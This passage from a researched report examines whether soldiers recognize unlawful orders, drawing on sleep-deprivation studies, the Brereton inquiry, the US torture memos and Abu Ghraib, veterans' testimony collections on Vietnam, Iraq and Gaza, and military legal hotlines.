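Tired people may also need more time to make moral judgments. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (Killgore and colleagues, 2007), 26 adults judged moral dilemmas when rested and again after two nights awake. They became slower only on emotionally charged dilemmas. In a statement from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore cautioned that the findings did not show a decline in morality or in the quality of people's moral beliefs. A delay could still matter when a soldier has seconds to respond to an order, because he has practiced obeying and might do so before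 he has judged whether the order is lawful.

Quick judgments of fact also suffer. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) describes a test in which 49 West Point cadets sorted items rapidly into categories. Cadets who went without sleep got worse at it, while those who slept improved. Soldiers make a similar judgment when they decide whether someone is a threat. In a close-combat drill in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, seven of 24 participants fired on an unarmed person. Six fired on a person who behaved aggressively and two on a person who was passive, with one participant firing on both. They had no orders to fire and presumably misjudged the danger.

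A soldier who makes such a mistake may know the law well but apply it to the wrong facts. *Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) reviews research in which stress narrowed people's attention and made them rely more on automatic responses. It recommends adding moral dilemmas to the most demanding field exercises, as the Australian college has done, instead of teaching ethics only in classrooms.

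There is less research on whether exhaustion weakens the will to do what one knows is right. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night. People who cheat generally know that they are cheating, so this looks like a loss of self-control. But cheating for one's own benefit is very different from obeying a superior, and the review found few studies of ethical decisions.

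### Prisoners in Afghanistan

In November 2020 the Australian Defence Force published the report of a four-year inquiry into its special forces, led by the judge Paul Brereton. According to a summary in Good Authority by Andrew Bell, Thomas Gift and Charles Miller, the inquiry found that members of the special forces killed 39 defenseless Afghan civilians and detainees between 2005 and 2016. None of the killings took place in the confusion of battle. Patrol commanders ordered junior soldiers to murder detainees as their "first kill", a practice the soldiers called "blooding".

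The junior soldiers should have had little trouble recognizing that these orders to kill prisoners were unlawful. The inquiry also found that patrols placed weapons or radios beside some of the dead and made up cover stories for their reports. Like Medina's false reports after My Lai, this deception is better evidence of what the commanders who arranged it knew than of what a soldier on his first tour knew, since he may have learned of the cover story only after he had fired.

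Brereton placed the main responsibility on the patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. A new member of a small patrol depends on its commander for his safety, reputation and place in the unit, which helps explain why trained soldiers complied. These pressures mainly weaken a soldier's willingness to refuse.

Bell, Gift and Miller emphasize the culture of the units. Special forces are elite and insular, and commanders give them more independence, so a patrol can develop customs that contradict the army's official rules. Prejudice may have made this easier. In a 2017 survey of an Australian special forces unit by one of the three researchers, almost all members agreed that Islam promotes violence and terrorism. Such a culture could also weaken a new soldier's ability to recognize unlawful orders, if he came to think that killing detainees was a normal part of the war. But the patrols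 used cover stories, which suggests that they had not fully convinced themselves the killings were acceptable.

The three researchers also say that Australia's regular forces appear to have obeyed the law throughout their deployments to Iraq, East Timor and Solomon Islands. This only weakly supports the view that leadership matters more than conditions, because the regular forces served in different places from the special forces and did different work. Comparing special forces patrols on the same tour would be more informative.

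The researchers also describe a "paradox of rank", in which the junior leaders with the most influence over frontline soldiers are also more resistant to norms of restraint. Better officer training may therefore have little effect on a patrol whose sergeant ignores it.

The best-known prosecution is that of Ben Roberts-Smith, a former special forces soldier who holds the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. Police arrested him in April 2026. He is charged with murdering five unarmed detainees, or ordering their murders, between 2009 and 2012, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026). He denies murdering anyone. In mid-November he was on bail awaiting trial, according to The New Daily's *Ben Roberts-Smith's business empire takes a spirited turn* (2026). Because the charges include ordering murders, the trial may produce sworn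 testimony about how soldiers understood such orders at the time, though any witness who took part in a killing would have reason to say he had no choice.

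## Torture that government lawyers had approved

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American government lawyers advised that interrogators could lawfully strip prisoners, frighten them with dogs and make them hold painful positions, whereas no lawyer had told the Australian patrol commanders that they could kill prisoners. Other American government lawyers thought some of these interrogation methods were criminal. A soldier who doubted an order to use them therefore could not rely on a lawyer's approval to settle whether the order was lawful.

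### From the Geneva decision to the Guantánamo request

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry Into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) is the fullest account, drawing on more than 200,000 pages of documents and over 70 interviews. On February 7, 2002, President George W. Bush decided that the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and that Taliban prisoners were not prisoners of war. He also denied both groups the protection of Common Article 3, the conventions' minimum standard of humane treatment. As a matter of policy only, American forces still had to treat prisoners humanely and follow Geneva principles as far as military necessity allowed.

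On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee signed two memos as head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The first interpreted the federal law against torture to cover physical pain only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". Mental suffering had to cause significant psychological harm that lasted a long time, such as months or years. The second memo approved particular CIA techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

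Many of the military's new techniques came from the SERE program (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape), which prepares American troops for capture by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. Its instructors hood trainees, strip them, disrupt their sleep and put them in stress positions. One instructor explained that the training was based on illegal treatment of prisoners. The military was therefore borrowing methods it already taught its own people were unlawful.

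On October 11, 2002, the commander of the interrogation task force at Guantánamo Bay asked permission to use 18 techniques in three categories. The first included yelling and deception. The second included stress positions, isolation, hooding, 20-hour interrogations, removal of clothing and exploiting prisoners' fears, such as a fear of dogs. The third included convincing a prisoner that he or his family was about to die, using a wet towel to make him think he was suffocating, and light pushing.

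Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the task force's legal adviser, wrote a memo supporting the request. She argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect these prisoners and that the Army's interrogation manual, which followed the conventions, was not binding. The United States had accepted the international ban on cruel treatment only as far as its own Constitution banned such treatment. She read the Constitution as allowing force that could plausibly seem necessary for a legitimate government purpose, if the interrogator did not act sadistically. The law against torture required a specific intent to cause severe pain or lasting mental harm. Beaver assumed that interrogators would not inflict severe pain, and she did not research whether the techniques caused lasting harm. Guantánamo's behavioral scientists had warned that harm might emerge months or years later.

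Beaver recognized that some of the techniques would be assault under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. She still recommended approval, and advised giving interrogators permission or immunity in advance, because she mistakenly believed that a superior could remove the legal problem. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority that would let a commander permit a crime beforehand. Beaver had written the memo over a holiday weekend, asked for help from higher headquarters, and expected more senior lawyers to review it. She later said she was "shocked" that the Pentagon had relied on her opinion.

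### The lawyers who objected

In November 2002 all four services commented on the request. The Army's lawyers thought that death threats and simulated suffocation clearly violated the law against torture, and that stress positions and the use of phobias were inhumane. The Air Force and the Marine Corps also raised serious legal concerns, while the Navy asked for a more detailed review. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, started one. She said the chairman told her to stop because William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, did not want the request and the services' comments to circulate. Neither man remembered this or disputed it.

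Haynes recommended 15 of the 18 techniques in a one-page memo. He later cited only one written legal opinion in support, Beaver's. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the 15 techniques on December 2 and added a handwritten note asking why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day.

In the Department of the Navy's *Statement for the Record* (2004), Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, described how he became involved with interrogations at Guantánamo, which were not his responsibility. On December 17, 2002, the director of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told him that its agents had heard of physical abuse and degrading treatment there. The agents believed this was unlawful and contrary to American values, and the director said they would not take part even if ordered to. They had heard that someone senior in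 Washington had approved it, but they had not seen the approval or any legal memo.

The service's chief psychologist, Michael Gelles, told Mora that civilian investigators at Guantánamo had years of experience in lawful interrogation, while the military interrogators were typically young and had little or none. This may explain why the civilians recognized the problem more readily. But nobody had ordered them to use the techniques, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have refused.

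Mora read Rumsfeld's approval and Beaver's memo two days later. He objected mainly that they set no clear limit. He asked Haynes how long interrogators could keep a prisoner in a dark cell, and whether they could exploit a phobia by shutting him in a coffin. Techniques that were tolerable on their own might also amount to torture when combined. Recognizing these problems takes more legal judgment than recognizing that an order to shoot prisoners is unlawful.

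Mora first assumed that the approval was an oversight and that Haynes would quickly correct it. When he learned in January that the abuse was continuing, he told Haynes he would sign a memo calling most of the harsher techniques unlawful unless Rumsfeld suspended them. Rumsfeld did so that day, January 15, 2003.

Mora wrote his account in July 2004, when the Abu Ghraib scandal had given officials good reason to present themselves as early objectors. But he attached emails and memos from the time of the events, and the Senate inquiry supports his account.

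Rumsfeld then had Haynes set up a working group of Pentagon lawyers and officials. Its early draft concluded that death threats and simulated suffocation would probably be torture. But Haynes had asked the OLC for an opinion, and the group's leaders treated it as binding. In it, John Yoo argued that the criminal laws against assault, maiming and torture did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy combatants. Dalton said the group could not argue with him. When Mora asked whether the president could order torture, Yoo said yes.

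Lederman (2005), in *The JAG Memos on Military Interrogation and OLC’s Legal Analysis*, reprints the objections that senior lawyers of the four services wrote in February and March 2003:

- Jack Rives of the Air Force accepted that the military had to follow the OLC's opinions. But he warned that several techniques were crimes on their face and that nobody could be sure any defense would succeed at trial.
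- Thomas Romig of the Army doubted that courts would accept that the president's wartime powers overrode criminal law. If they did not, soldiers who obeyed could face prosecution.
- Kevin Sandkuhler of the Marine Corps pointed out that the OLC had ignored the Uniform Code of Military Justice.
- Michael Lohr of the Navy accepted that much of the law did not protect these particular prisoners, but asked whether the techniques were the "right thing" for American troops to use.

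These lawyers agreed more about the danger to troops than about the law. Their memos are still better evidence of recognition than most testimony about unlawful orders, because the lawyers wrote them a year before the Abu Ghraib photographs became public. The critics did not object to every technique. At one meeting of the working group, Haynes presented a chart that marked techniques green, yellow or red according to their legality. Mora thought the chart was correct and believed everyone else there agreed.

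Rives also warned that the prisoners' special status was a legal distinction that "may be lost on the members of the armed forces". Soldiers who had learned that these techniques were unlawful would see their own government approve them.

### From Guantánamo to Abu Ghraib

The techniques Rumsfeld had approved kept spreading after he withdrew his approval. In January 2003 Captain Carolyn Wood, an intelligence officer in Afghanistan, saw a presentation that listed them. On January 24, nine days after the withdrawal, the legal adviser to conventional forces in Afghanistan recommended removing prisoners' clothing and discussed exploiting a fear of dogs. A special operations task force then took a set of interrogation procedures from Afghanistan to Iraq. By that summer Wood was in charge of interrogation at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, where she proposed using the task force's policy almost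 unchanged.

In August 2003 an officer at the military headquarters in Iraq emailed units to ask for a "wish list" of interrogation techniques and told them that "the gloves are coming off". On September 14 the commander, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, approved stress positions, sleep management and the use of dogs, although he knew lawyers were still discussing whether some of the techniques were legal. He dropped many of them on October 12 after lawyers at a higher headquarters objected, but he left it unclear whether interrogators could still use dogs.

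The legal argument for allowing these techniques at Guantánamo was not valid in Iraq, where the Geneva Conventions applied. Interrogators had received the list of techniques without the legal reasoning that limited where they could use them.

Major General Antonio Taguba investigated Abu Ghraib for the Army in early 2004. His report describes how guards beat prisoners, sexually humiliated and assaulted them, piled them up naked and threatened them with dogs, mostly in the last three months of 2003. The table separates practices that senior officials had approved from those they had not.

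| Practice at Abu Ghraib | Guantánamo approval, December 2002 | Iraq policy, September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress positions | Approved | Approved |
| Use of dogs | Approved | Approved, then unclear from October |
| Removal of clothing | Approved | Not included |
| Beatings | Not approved | Not approved |
| Sexual humiliation and assault | Not approved | Not approved |

Removing prisoners' clothing falls between the two groups. Major General George Fay, who conducted another Army investigation, found that interrogators had "imported" the practice from Guantánamo and Afghanistan, and that it contributed to an environment that seemed to condone degradation. A guard who saw interrogators keep prisoners naked could more easily believe that further humiliation was acceptable. Gelles had warned Mora of a similar process called "force drift", in which interrogators who find some force useful come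 to believe that more must be better.

Sources disagree about how far the legal approvals caused the abuse. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *Bush Has Authority to Legally Order Torture, Administration Lawyers Argued*, called the methods that Rumsfeld adopted for Guantánamo in April 2003 humane and legal, and pointed out that they were narrower than some officials had proposed. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame to low-ranking soldiers (Levin (2009), in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*). The committee concluded that the policies were a direct cause of abuse in both places.

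The dates complicate that conclusion. According to several witnesses, interrogators at Guantánamo brought dogs into the questioning of a prisoner named Mohammed al-Khatani around October 5, 2002, before anyone had formally requested permission. Interrogators wanted harsher methods before they had the legal advice. The approvals had more effect on what followed, because they let officers write the techniques into standing procedures and pass them on to units whose members had never heard the objections.

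### What soldiers in Iraq recognized

Sergeant Javal Davis, a guard at Abu Ghraib, told investigators that he had seen treatment he questioned morally. He said he had heard that the intelligence wing had its own rules, and he assumed that someone would have spoken up if the treatment broke them. Davis later pleaded guilty to abusing prisoners, so he had reason to make his mistake sound innocent. Still, his statement is a plausible account of how official approval could keep a soldier from recognizing that an order is unlawful.

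In January 2004, Specialist Joseph Darby, a reservist in the same company as Davis, found photographs of the abuse on discs that a fellow guard had given him, and he handed them to Army investigators. He needed no legal analysis to see that the abuse was wrong, and later explained that it violated his own beliefs and what he had learned about the rules of war. But Darby was reporting what others had done rather than refusing an order, and the pictures showed acts that no policy allowed, which made their illegality easier to recognize.

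William Kimbro, a Navy dog handler, faced a harder legal question because the policy on dogs was unclear. Taguba commended him for refusing to take part in improper interrogations despite pressure from intelligence personnel.

In September 2003 the agency that oversees SERE training sent Colonel Steven Kleinman, an Air Force reservist, and two colleagues to Iraq to support a special operations task force. Kleinman told the Senate committee that he had intervened to stop abusive interrogations, and that his colleagues had stripped a hooded prisoner and left him shackled and standing for 12 hours. Though the comparison is rough, all three worked for the same agency and had permission to use SERE techniques, so official approval alone does not explain how they behaved. His colleagues may have believed that the permission made the treatment lawful, or may not have cared whether it was.

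Captain Ian Fishback of the 82nd Airborne Division had graduated from West Point, whose training Bell linked to greater concern for civilians. In September 2005 he wrote to Senator John McCain that his superiors had led him to believe that US policy did not require troops to apply the Geneva Conventions in Afghanistan or Iraq. He began to question this in May 2004, when he heard Rumsfeld testify that American forces followed the conventions in Iraq. For 17 months he asked commanders, military lawyers and others which standards governed the treatment of prisoners, but never got a clear, consistent answer. Fishback knew the law of war better than most soldiers, but he could not apply it confidently without knowing which rules his government accepted.

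Human Rights First, an advocacy group, blamed equivocation by officials for the tolerance of torture that soldiers and Marines expressed in the Army's 2006 survey. That is possible, but the survey did not cover where those views came from.

### The defense of relying on legal advice

In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which McCain had championed. It forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere in the world. But it defines such treatment by reference to the Constitution, as Beaver had done when she approved the Guantánamo techniques. The act removed the argument that location mattered, but left unsettled which techniques were cruel.

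The act also gave interrogators a defense, now in the U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter. It covers American personnel who are sued or prosecuted for detaining or interrogating foreigners whom the president or his designees believed to be involved in serious international terrorism. The government must have officially authorized the practice and determined at the time that it was lawful. The defense also requires that the defendant did not know the practice was unlawful and that "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known.

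This is the same ordinary-person test that American military courts apply to soldiers who plead superior orders. Under the act, an interrogator's good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "should be an important factor, among others" in applying the test. Such advice does not guarantee acquittal, and the act states that it grants no immunity from prosecution.

An interrogator who used a stress position at Guantánamo in December 2002, after a lawyer had told him it was lawful, could use this defense, though a court might still find that an ordinary person would have known it was unlawful. A guard who beat a prisoner at Abu Ghraib could not, because nobody had authorized beatings. An interrogator who had read Beaver's whole memo would have a weaker defense than one who had heard only that she approved, because the memo identified some of the techniques as assault.

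In January 2009 President Barack Obama limited interrogators in armed conflicts to the techniques listed in the Army's then-current field manual. He also barred them from relying on interpretations of interrogation law that the Justice Department had issued between September 11, 2001, and January 20, 2009, unless the attorney general gave further guidance. A list of permitted techniques is much easier for a soldier to apply than a ban on cruelty, and is closer to what Fishback had asked for.

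### Whether soldiers could reasonably trust the advice

There is a strong case for excusing a junior interrogator who trusted official advice. The law lets soldiers presume that orders are lawful, and even Rives, one of the Air Force's top lawyers, accepted that the OLC's opinions bound the military. A 20-year-old interrogator could hardly have seen an error that the Pentagon's working group could not correct. He also could not have learned that senior lawyers disagreed. According to Human Rights First's *Memos Reveal Military Lawyers’ Anger Over White House Interrogation Policy*, the administration had tried to keep their memos classified. If he believed the government lawyers' conclusions, he was following what Vallini calls a guiding order.

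Still, some of the approved treatment was so cruel that people could recognize it as unlawful without a lawyer. Naval investigators thought it unlawful before they had seen any legal opinion, and troops had learned in training that the law protects prisoners. The lawyers' approval is also a weaker excuse because their memos were secret, so few guards can have relied on them. Most would have relied on what their superiors told them, as in any other case of superior orders.

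The excuse is most convincing for techniques whose effects depend on how far they are taken, such as isolation or long interrogations. It is much weaker for stripping a prisoner and terrifying him with a dog, and it does not apply to the beatings and sexual assaults that no lawyer had approved.

### Lawyers as a source of misses

Mora and the services' lawyers recognized illegality that Rumsfeld either missed or disregarded, and Mora helped get the first set of techniques withdrawn. But Beaver, Bybee and Yoo gave commanders reasons to treat unlawful conduct as lawful. Legal advisers can therefore lead commanders to miss illegality as well as help them recognize it, and an adviser's mistake affects more people than a soldier's does.

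Suppose a hundred interrogators judge an unlawful technique independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of recognizing that it is unlawful. About 80 of them will do so. If they all instead defer to one lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time, they will do better on average, but 5 percent of the time they will all be wrong together and none will object.

A second legal opinion reduces this risk only if the people in charge listen to it. In November 2002 the Pentagon had several opinions, and Haynes relied on the one that supported approval. The Justice Department's lawyers have since advised that the 2025 boat strikes were lawful, so it is still unsettled how much weight such an opinion should carry.

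Correcting a mistaken legal opinion also takes time. The Justice Department told the Pentagon in December 2003 to stop relying on Yoo's memo and withdrew Bybee's first memo in June 2004. But in a letter that July, the Department of Justice (2004) assured the CIA that it could lawfully use nine techniques, not including waterboarding, on a particular prisoner.

Lawyers who object also need to know what their government is doing. In the summer of 2004 Mora still believed that the abuse at Guantánamo had ended in January 2003 and that every technique approved there since then was lawful. But in August 2003 Rumsfeld had approved a plan for interrogating another prisoner, Mohamedou Ould Slahi, that apparently included hooding and sensory deprivation. Mora had also assumed that the working group never finished its report. In May 2004 he heard the report mentioned in televised hearings on Abu Ghraib,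 and then learned that the Pentagon had completed it more than a year earlier without sending him the final version.

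## Soldiers' own accounts of rules they thought unlawful

The Abu Ghraib investigators had memos and sworn statements, but much of what is publicly known about loose firing rules in other wars comes from soldiers who chose to talk, usually to groups that opposed the war or occupation they had served in. Their accounts mostly concern rules of engagement that set whom whole units could shoot, rather than a single order to kill particular people.

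### How the organizations collected testimony

Vietnam Veterans Against the War held the three-day Winter Soldier hearings in Detroit in early 1971. More than 100 veterans testified publicly under their own names, and the organizers checked their discharge papers. The group wanted to end the war and to show that massacres like My Lai resulted from American policy. In March 2008, Iraq Veterans Against the War, which wanted an immediate withdrawal from Iraq, held four days of hearings near Washington with the same name and format. Dozens of veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan testified, and the organizers again checked service records.

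Breaking the Silence, which Israeli veterans founded in 2004, interviews about 100 soldiers a year face to face and publishes most of their accounts anonymously. More than 1,000 soldiers have testified. The group says on its website that its researchers check whether each witness is credible, then compare the account with other sources, such as soldiers who were nearby, journalists and Palestinian residents. Israel's military censor reviews each testimony before publication. The group aims to end Israel's military rule over Palestinians rather than make it more humane.

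Three of Breaking the Silence's collections cover fighting in Gaza. *Soldiers’ Testimonies from Operation Cast Lead, Gaza 2009* (2009) covers the operation of 2008–09, and most of its witnesses were still serving in their units. *This is How We Fought in Gaza* contains 111 testimonies about the 2014 operation, and about a quarter of the witnesses were officers. *The Perimeter* (2025) covers the buffer zone that the army cleared inside Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The Jerusalem Post reports that *The Perimeter* had over ten witnesses, and The Guardian interviewed four of them for *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create ‘kill zone’, soldiers say*.

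| Collection | Witnesses | Names public? | Delay after the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Soldier, 1971 | More than 100 | Yes | Varied, often years |
| Winter Soldier, 2008 | Dozens | Yes | Varied, up to about six years |
| Gaza, 2008–09 | About 30 | No | About five months |
| Gaza, 2014 | More than 60 | No | Eight or nine months |
| Gaza buffer zone, 2023–24 | More than 10 | No | Four to eighteen months |

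### Places where anyone could be shot

Witnesses in 1971 described free-fire zones in Vietnam, and soldiers who fought in Gaza described something similar. A first sergeant who served in Gaza in 2014 said that a person did not need a weapon or binoculars to become a target, and that "he just needs to be there". His unit had a saying that nobody in the area was uninvolved. According to Breaking the Silence, Israel's official orders allowed soldiers to fire only after identifying a weapon, hostile intent and a realistic ability to do harm.

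Commanders justified the looser rule by pointing out that the army had dropped leaflets telling residents to leave. But civilians who ignore a warning, or have nowhere to go, keep their legal protection. Human Rights Watch (2015) identified the army's assumptions about people who stayed after a warning as one of two main problems in the 2014 testimonies. The leaflets could also make the rule harder to recognize as unlawful. One captain found it "very reassuring" that the army had warned people. The law encourages warning civilians, so a soldier could easily take the warning as proof that the whole operation was lawful. A soldier might also have believed that no civilians were left, in which case he was mistaken about the facts.

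In the buffer zone, the army drew a line and treated people who crossed it as threats. A sergeant first class who served in northern Gaza in August 2024 told Breaking the Silence that the orders were to kill adult men and to drive women and children away with warning fire. Nothing on the ground marked the line, and reservists kept asking whether Palestinians had been told about it: "Do they know such a thing exists?" Major Malinki said he had asked much the same question about the curfew at Kafr Qassem. The sergeant said there was no real answer to the reservists' question, but he still reasoned as if the Palestinians knew, wondering what kind of idiot would enter a known kill zone unless he was ready to die.

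### Permission that nobody quite gave

Some commanders loosened the rules without issuing an order that a lawyer could examine. A reservist who fought in Gaza in 2009 told Breaking the Silence that officers had told his unit to shoot if they felt afraid or saw movement. Nobody used the words "shoot anything that moves", he said, but the unit had no instruction to fire only at real threats. At the 2008 Winter Soldier hearings, the former Marine Jason Washburn said that superiors had encouraged troops in Iraq, through hints more than orders, to carry spare weapons they could leave beside a civilian they had shot by mistake. These accounts fit the Red Cross finding that implicit permission seems to cause more violations than explicit orders.

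In 2014 a battalion commander in Gaza was asked for the rules of engagement on the night his troops went in. According to the captain who had found the leaflets reassuring, the commander answered only, "We are entering a war zone." The captain took this to mean that soldiers should shoot anyone they saw. Before the 2012 operation in Gaza, the captain had received a kit that included a booklet on how to treat civilians, but there was no booklet in 2014.

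The captain and other junior officers then met and wrote their own rules. Their soldiers could enter houses with grenades and gunfire, but were to use their judgment and not shoot if they came across a woman or child. As far as the captain could remember, soldiers also had to fire warning shots before shooting at a suspect. The captain told Breaking the Silence that these rules contradicted the battalion commander's.

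### Seeing the problem then or later

A soldier who realized only months later that a firing rule was unlawful failed to recognize it at the time, however firmly he condemns it now. Most people who testify to Breaking the Silence do so several years after their service, by which time they may have left the army, talked to other veterans and read about the war. As a result, a witness may remember doubts he never had. He may also exaggerate how little he noticed at the time, if he sees testifying as taking responsibility for what he did.

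The captain's account is good evidence that he recognized the problem at the time, because it describes what he did about it, which his fellow officers and soldiers could confirm. But he described filling a "vacuum" with common sense, so he may have noticed that the rules were missing or dangerous without deciding that they were unlawful.

A soldier who served in Gaza in 2009 described troops sending Palestinian civilians into houses to check for gunmen, and advancing with rifle barrels resting on civilians' shoulders. Israel's Supreme Court had banned the army from using civilians in this way in 2005. The soldier said that commanders told him about things that had bothered them and raised the practice at the unit's final debriefing, but that they had gone along with it because those were the instructions. The unit commander said he had not known and would look into it, and the soldier thought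 nothing substantial came of that. If the soldier is right, these commanders probably recognized a problem but complied anyway.

Another 2009 witness saw the body of an elderly man. The witness's commander had shot the man by mistake when entering a family's yard. The witness meant to write to the battalion commander about what was happening in the battalion, but never found the time. He thought some people deserved prison, but he was "against informing on people" and believed the commander who shot the man had not broken his orders. His intention to write is weaker evidence than a complaint at a debriefing, because nobody else can confirm it.

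Others admit that they saw nothing wrong. One soldier heard his battalion commander say before the 2009 invasion that anyone who was unsure should shoot, and "pretty much agreed with him". A tank soldier who fought in 2014 said that firing at suspects without asking permission "doesn't feel strange" when a unit has done it in nearly every battle. These admissions are fairly believable, since neither man gains much by making them. WGBH (2015) interviewed a third soldier, who had joined in a game of trying to hit moving cars with tank fire. Looking back, he thought commanders had "let loose" and used the war as an excuse. He knew he had learned to behave differently in earlier postings, but it is unclear from the interview whether that bothered him while he was firing.

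Soldiers can also mistake lawful acts for unlawful ones. One 2009 witness was shocked at the use of white phosphorus, a chemical that burns skin severely, because his training had taught him that the army did not use it. The law does not ban it outright. An army can use it to make smoke, for example, but firing it over a crowded neighborhood may be unlawful. A soldier who relied on that training would object to the unlawful uses, but also to some lawful ones.

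None of the organizations counted how many witnesses had recognized a violation when it happened. Their interviewers mostly asked what soldiers did and what their commanders told them. They rarely asked whether the soldiers had thought it was lawful. Some questions were leading. For example, the captain did not say that his rules contradicted his commander's until the interviewer suggested it.

### What armies and critics object to

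Self-selection is the main objection to using these accounts as a measurement. Soldiers who still think the rules were fine have little reason to contact Breaking the Silence, which opposes the occupation. Even if every witness had recognized the illegality at once, we would not know what share of the army did. The organization accepts part of this point, since it did not present its 2009 collection as a broad review of the soldiers and units involved.

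The Israeli nationalist group Ad-Kan (2021) objected that most of the 111 testimonies from 2014 were based on feelings and described the fighting without its context. Some testimonies do report impressions. Breaking the Silence replies that it checks the facts in each account but can't check a soldier's feelings. Those feelings are part of the evidence of whether soldiers recognize unlawful orders. Missing context is a more serious problem, because a rule to fire at a window may be lawful if soldiers have good reason to think a gunman is behind it.

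Officers who fought in 2014 gave a very different picture. A lieutenant told The Algemeiner that he had stressed precise fire to his soldiers, and that they had twice held fire on a suspected enemy for fear of hurting civilians. A battalion commander described asking for "permission after permission". Officers have an interest in defending their own conduct, but their accounts and the soldiers' may both be true. Breaking the Silence itself found significant differences between units and areas in 2009, so a few dozen witnesses can't establish what rules the whole army followed.

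The Israeli military complained that it could not investigate because Breaking the Silence had refused to give it any proof. According to DW, the organization answered that it had asked to meet the chief of staff about six weeks earlier, to share the 2014 testimonies before they were published. Its interviewers know who the witnesses are, but it withholds their names because they face threats. It also objects to investigations that blame a low-ranking soldier for what it regards as policy. These reasons are understandable, but an account that names neither the battalion nor the commander is hard for outsiders to test.

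Official inquiries have settled few of these disputes. After the 1971 hearings, Army investigators contacted many of the witnesses. Some would not give details, and nobody was charged. The historian Guenter Lewy later wrote that naval investigators had found impostors among the witnesses, but the Navy could not produce the report he relied on. In 2010 the Israeli military disciplined a battalion commander for letting a Palestinian man enter a house in Gaza to persuade gunmen to come out. This partly supports the 2009 testimony about sending civilians into houses.

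Breaking the Silence says that nobody has ever proved one of its testimonies false. The Independent reports that the organization discarded some accounts of the 2014 operation because it could not substantiate them, and that it caught a member of parliament posing as a combat veteran. But after its spokesman, Dean Issacharoff, publicly confessed to beating a Palestinian, Israeli prosecutors concluded in 2017 that the beating never took place. The organization replied that investigators had questioned the wrong Palestinian. It also cites military police investigators who told a television program that the authorities had closed dozens of cases because the truth could embarrass the state, so a closed case is poor evidence that a testimony was false.

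### Calls made before or during the events

Hindsight is less of a problem when soldiers ask for advice before deciding what to do. American troops can call the GI Rights Hotline, a network of nonprofit groups that counsels them on discharges and other rights, or contact the Orders Project, which refers them to lawyers. Military Times (2020) reports that Eugene Fidell and others founded the Orders Project after hearing that National Guard troops felt uneasy about their orders that June. *Why the "Orders Project" is troubling* (2020) warned that troops might misunderstand the project's offer. The Orders Project reminds troops that orders are presumed lawful.

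Both services heard from people involved in the 2025 boat strikes, whose legality is disputed. In Michigan Public's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes* (2025), Steve Woolford, a counselor at Quaker House, one of the hotline's member groups, described two of these callers, who worried that they were taking part in something illegal and could be punished for it. Frank Rosenblatt of the Orders Project said that calls had risen a lot over three months but would not give numbers. At least one caller was a drone pilot, but most had jobs closer to planning than to firing. Some were staff officers who had declined to approve the strikes and were under pressure to change their answer.

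These staff officers gave a professional judgment before the outcome was known, which is strong evidence that they had doubts at the time. The other callers had at least suspected a problem. In PBS News Hour's *Military personnel seek advice on whether orders are legal* (2025), Rosenblatt said most people who contact the Orders Project are officers. He thinks lower-ranking troops trust that the staff has checked an order before it reaches them, much as Maurer guessed. But officers may also be more likely to know the service exists. The Justice Department, which considers the strikes lawful, responded that troops would not be prosecuted for following the orders. Rosenblatt did not think the available facts made the orders manifestly unlawful.

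Many more calls came after the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps run the hotline, took on more than 80 new clients in March, almost twice its usual number for a year, according to NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* (2026). By May it had over 100, according to Mann-Shafir's *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (2026). If the May figure includes the March clients, most of the people it counts came in the first month of the war.

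Few of these calls concerned a particular order. Most callers wanted to apply for discharge as conscientious objectors, which requires a moral objection to war itself. Nearly all of them mentioned the bombing of a girls' school on the first day, which killed at least 165 civilians. NPR reports that the school may have appeared as a military building on outdated target lists, so the strike may have been a mistake rather than the result of an unlawful order. Woolford said many callers feared being asked to carry out illegal orders or becoming complicit in war crimes. These fears concern future orders and do not show how well the callers would recognize an unlawful one.

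The callers don't represent the force as a whole, because they were already worried, had heard of the service and were willing to use it. The 80 clients are also only about one in 16,000 of the 1.3 million people serving. The number of calls depends on the news, with surges when troops went to Los Angeles in 2025 and again when the Iran war began, so some callers may have picked up their doubts from public debate. Nobody calls a hotline about an order that seems normal, so the calls don't show how often soldiers fail to recognize unlawful orders.

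Individual cases could still be useful if the callers later agreed to share them. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* advises troops to write down at the time who gave an order, when and where, and who witnessed it. A dated note that also gave the soldier's reasons for doubting the order would be better evidence of what the soldier recognized when the order was given than an interview five years later.

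## How military legal advisers work and where their advice has failed

A commander planning an airstrike usually has a lawyer on the staff, while troops who doubt an order may have to call a hotline. The lawyer knows more law than almost any soldier and can often see the target before the attack, so advisers should be much better than soldiers at recognizing unlawful orders if commanders consult them, tell them the right facts and listen to their advice.

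### The adviser's place in the command

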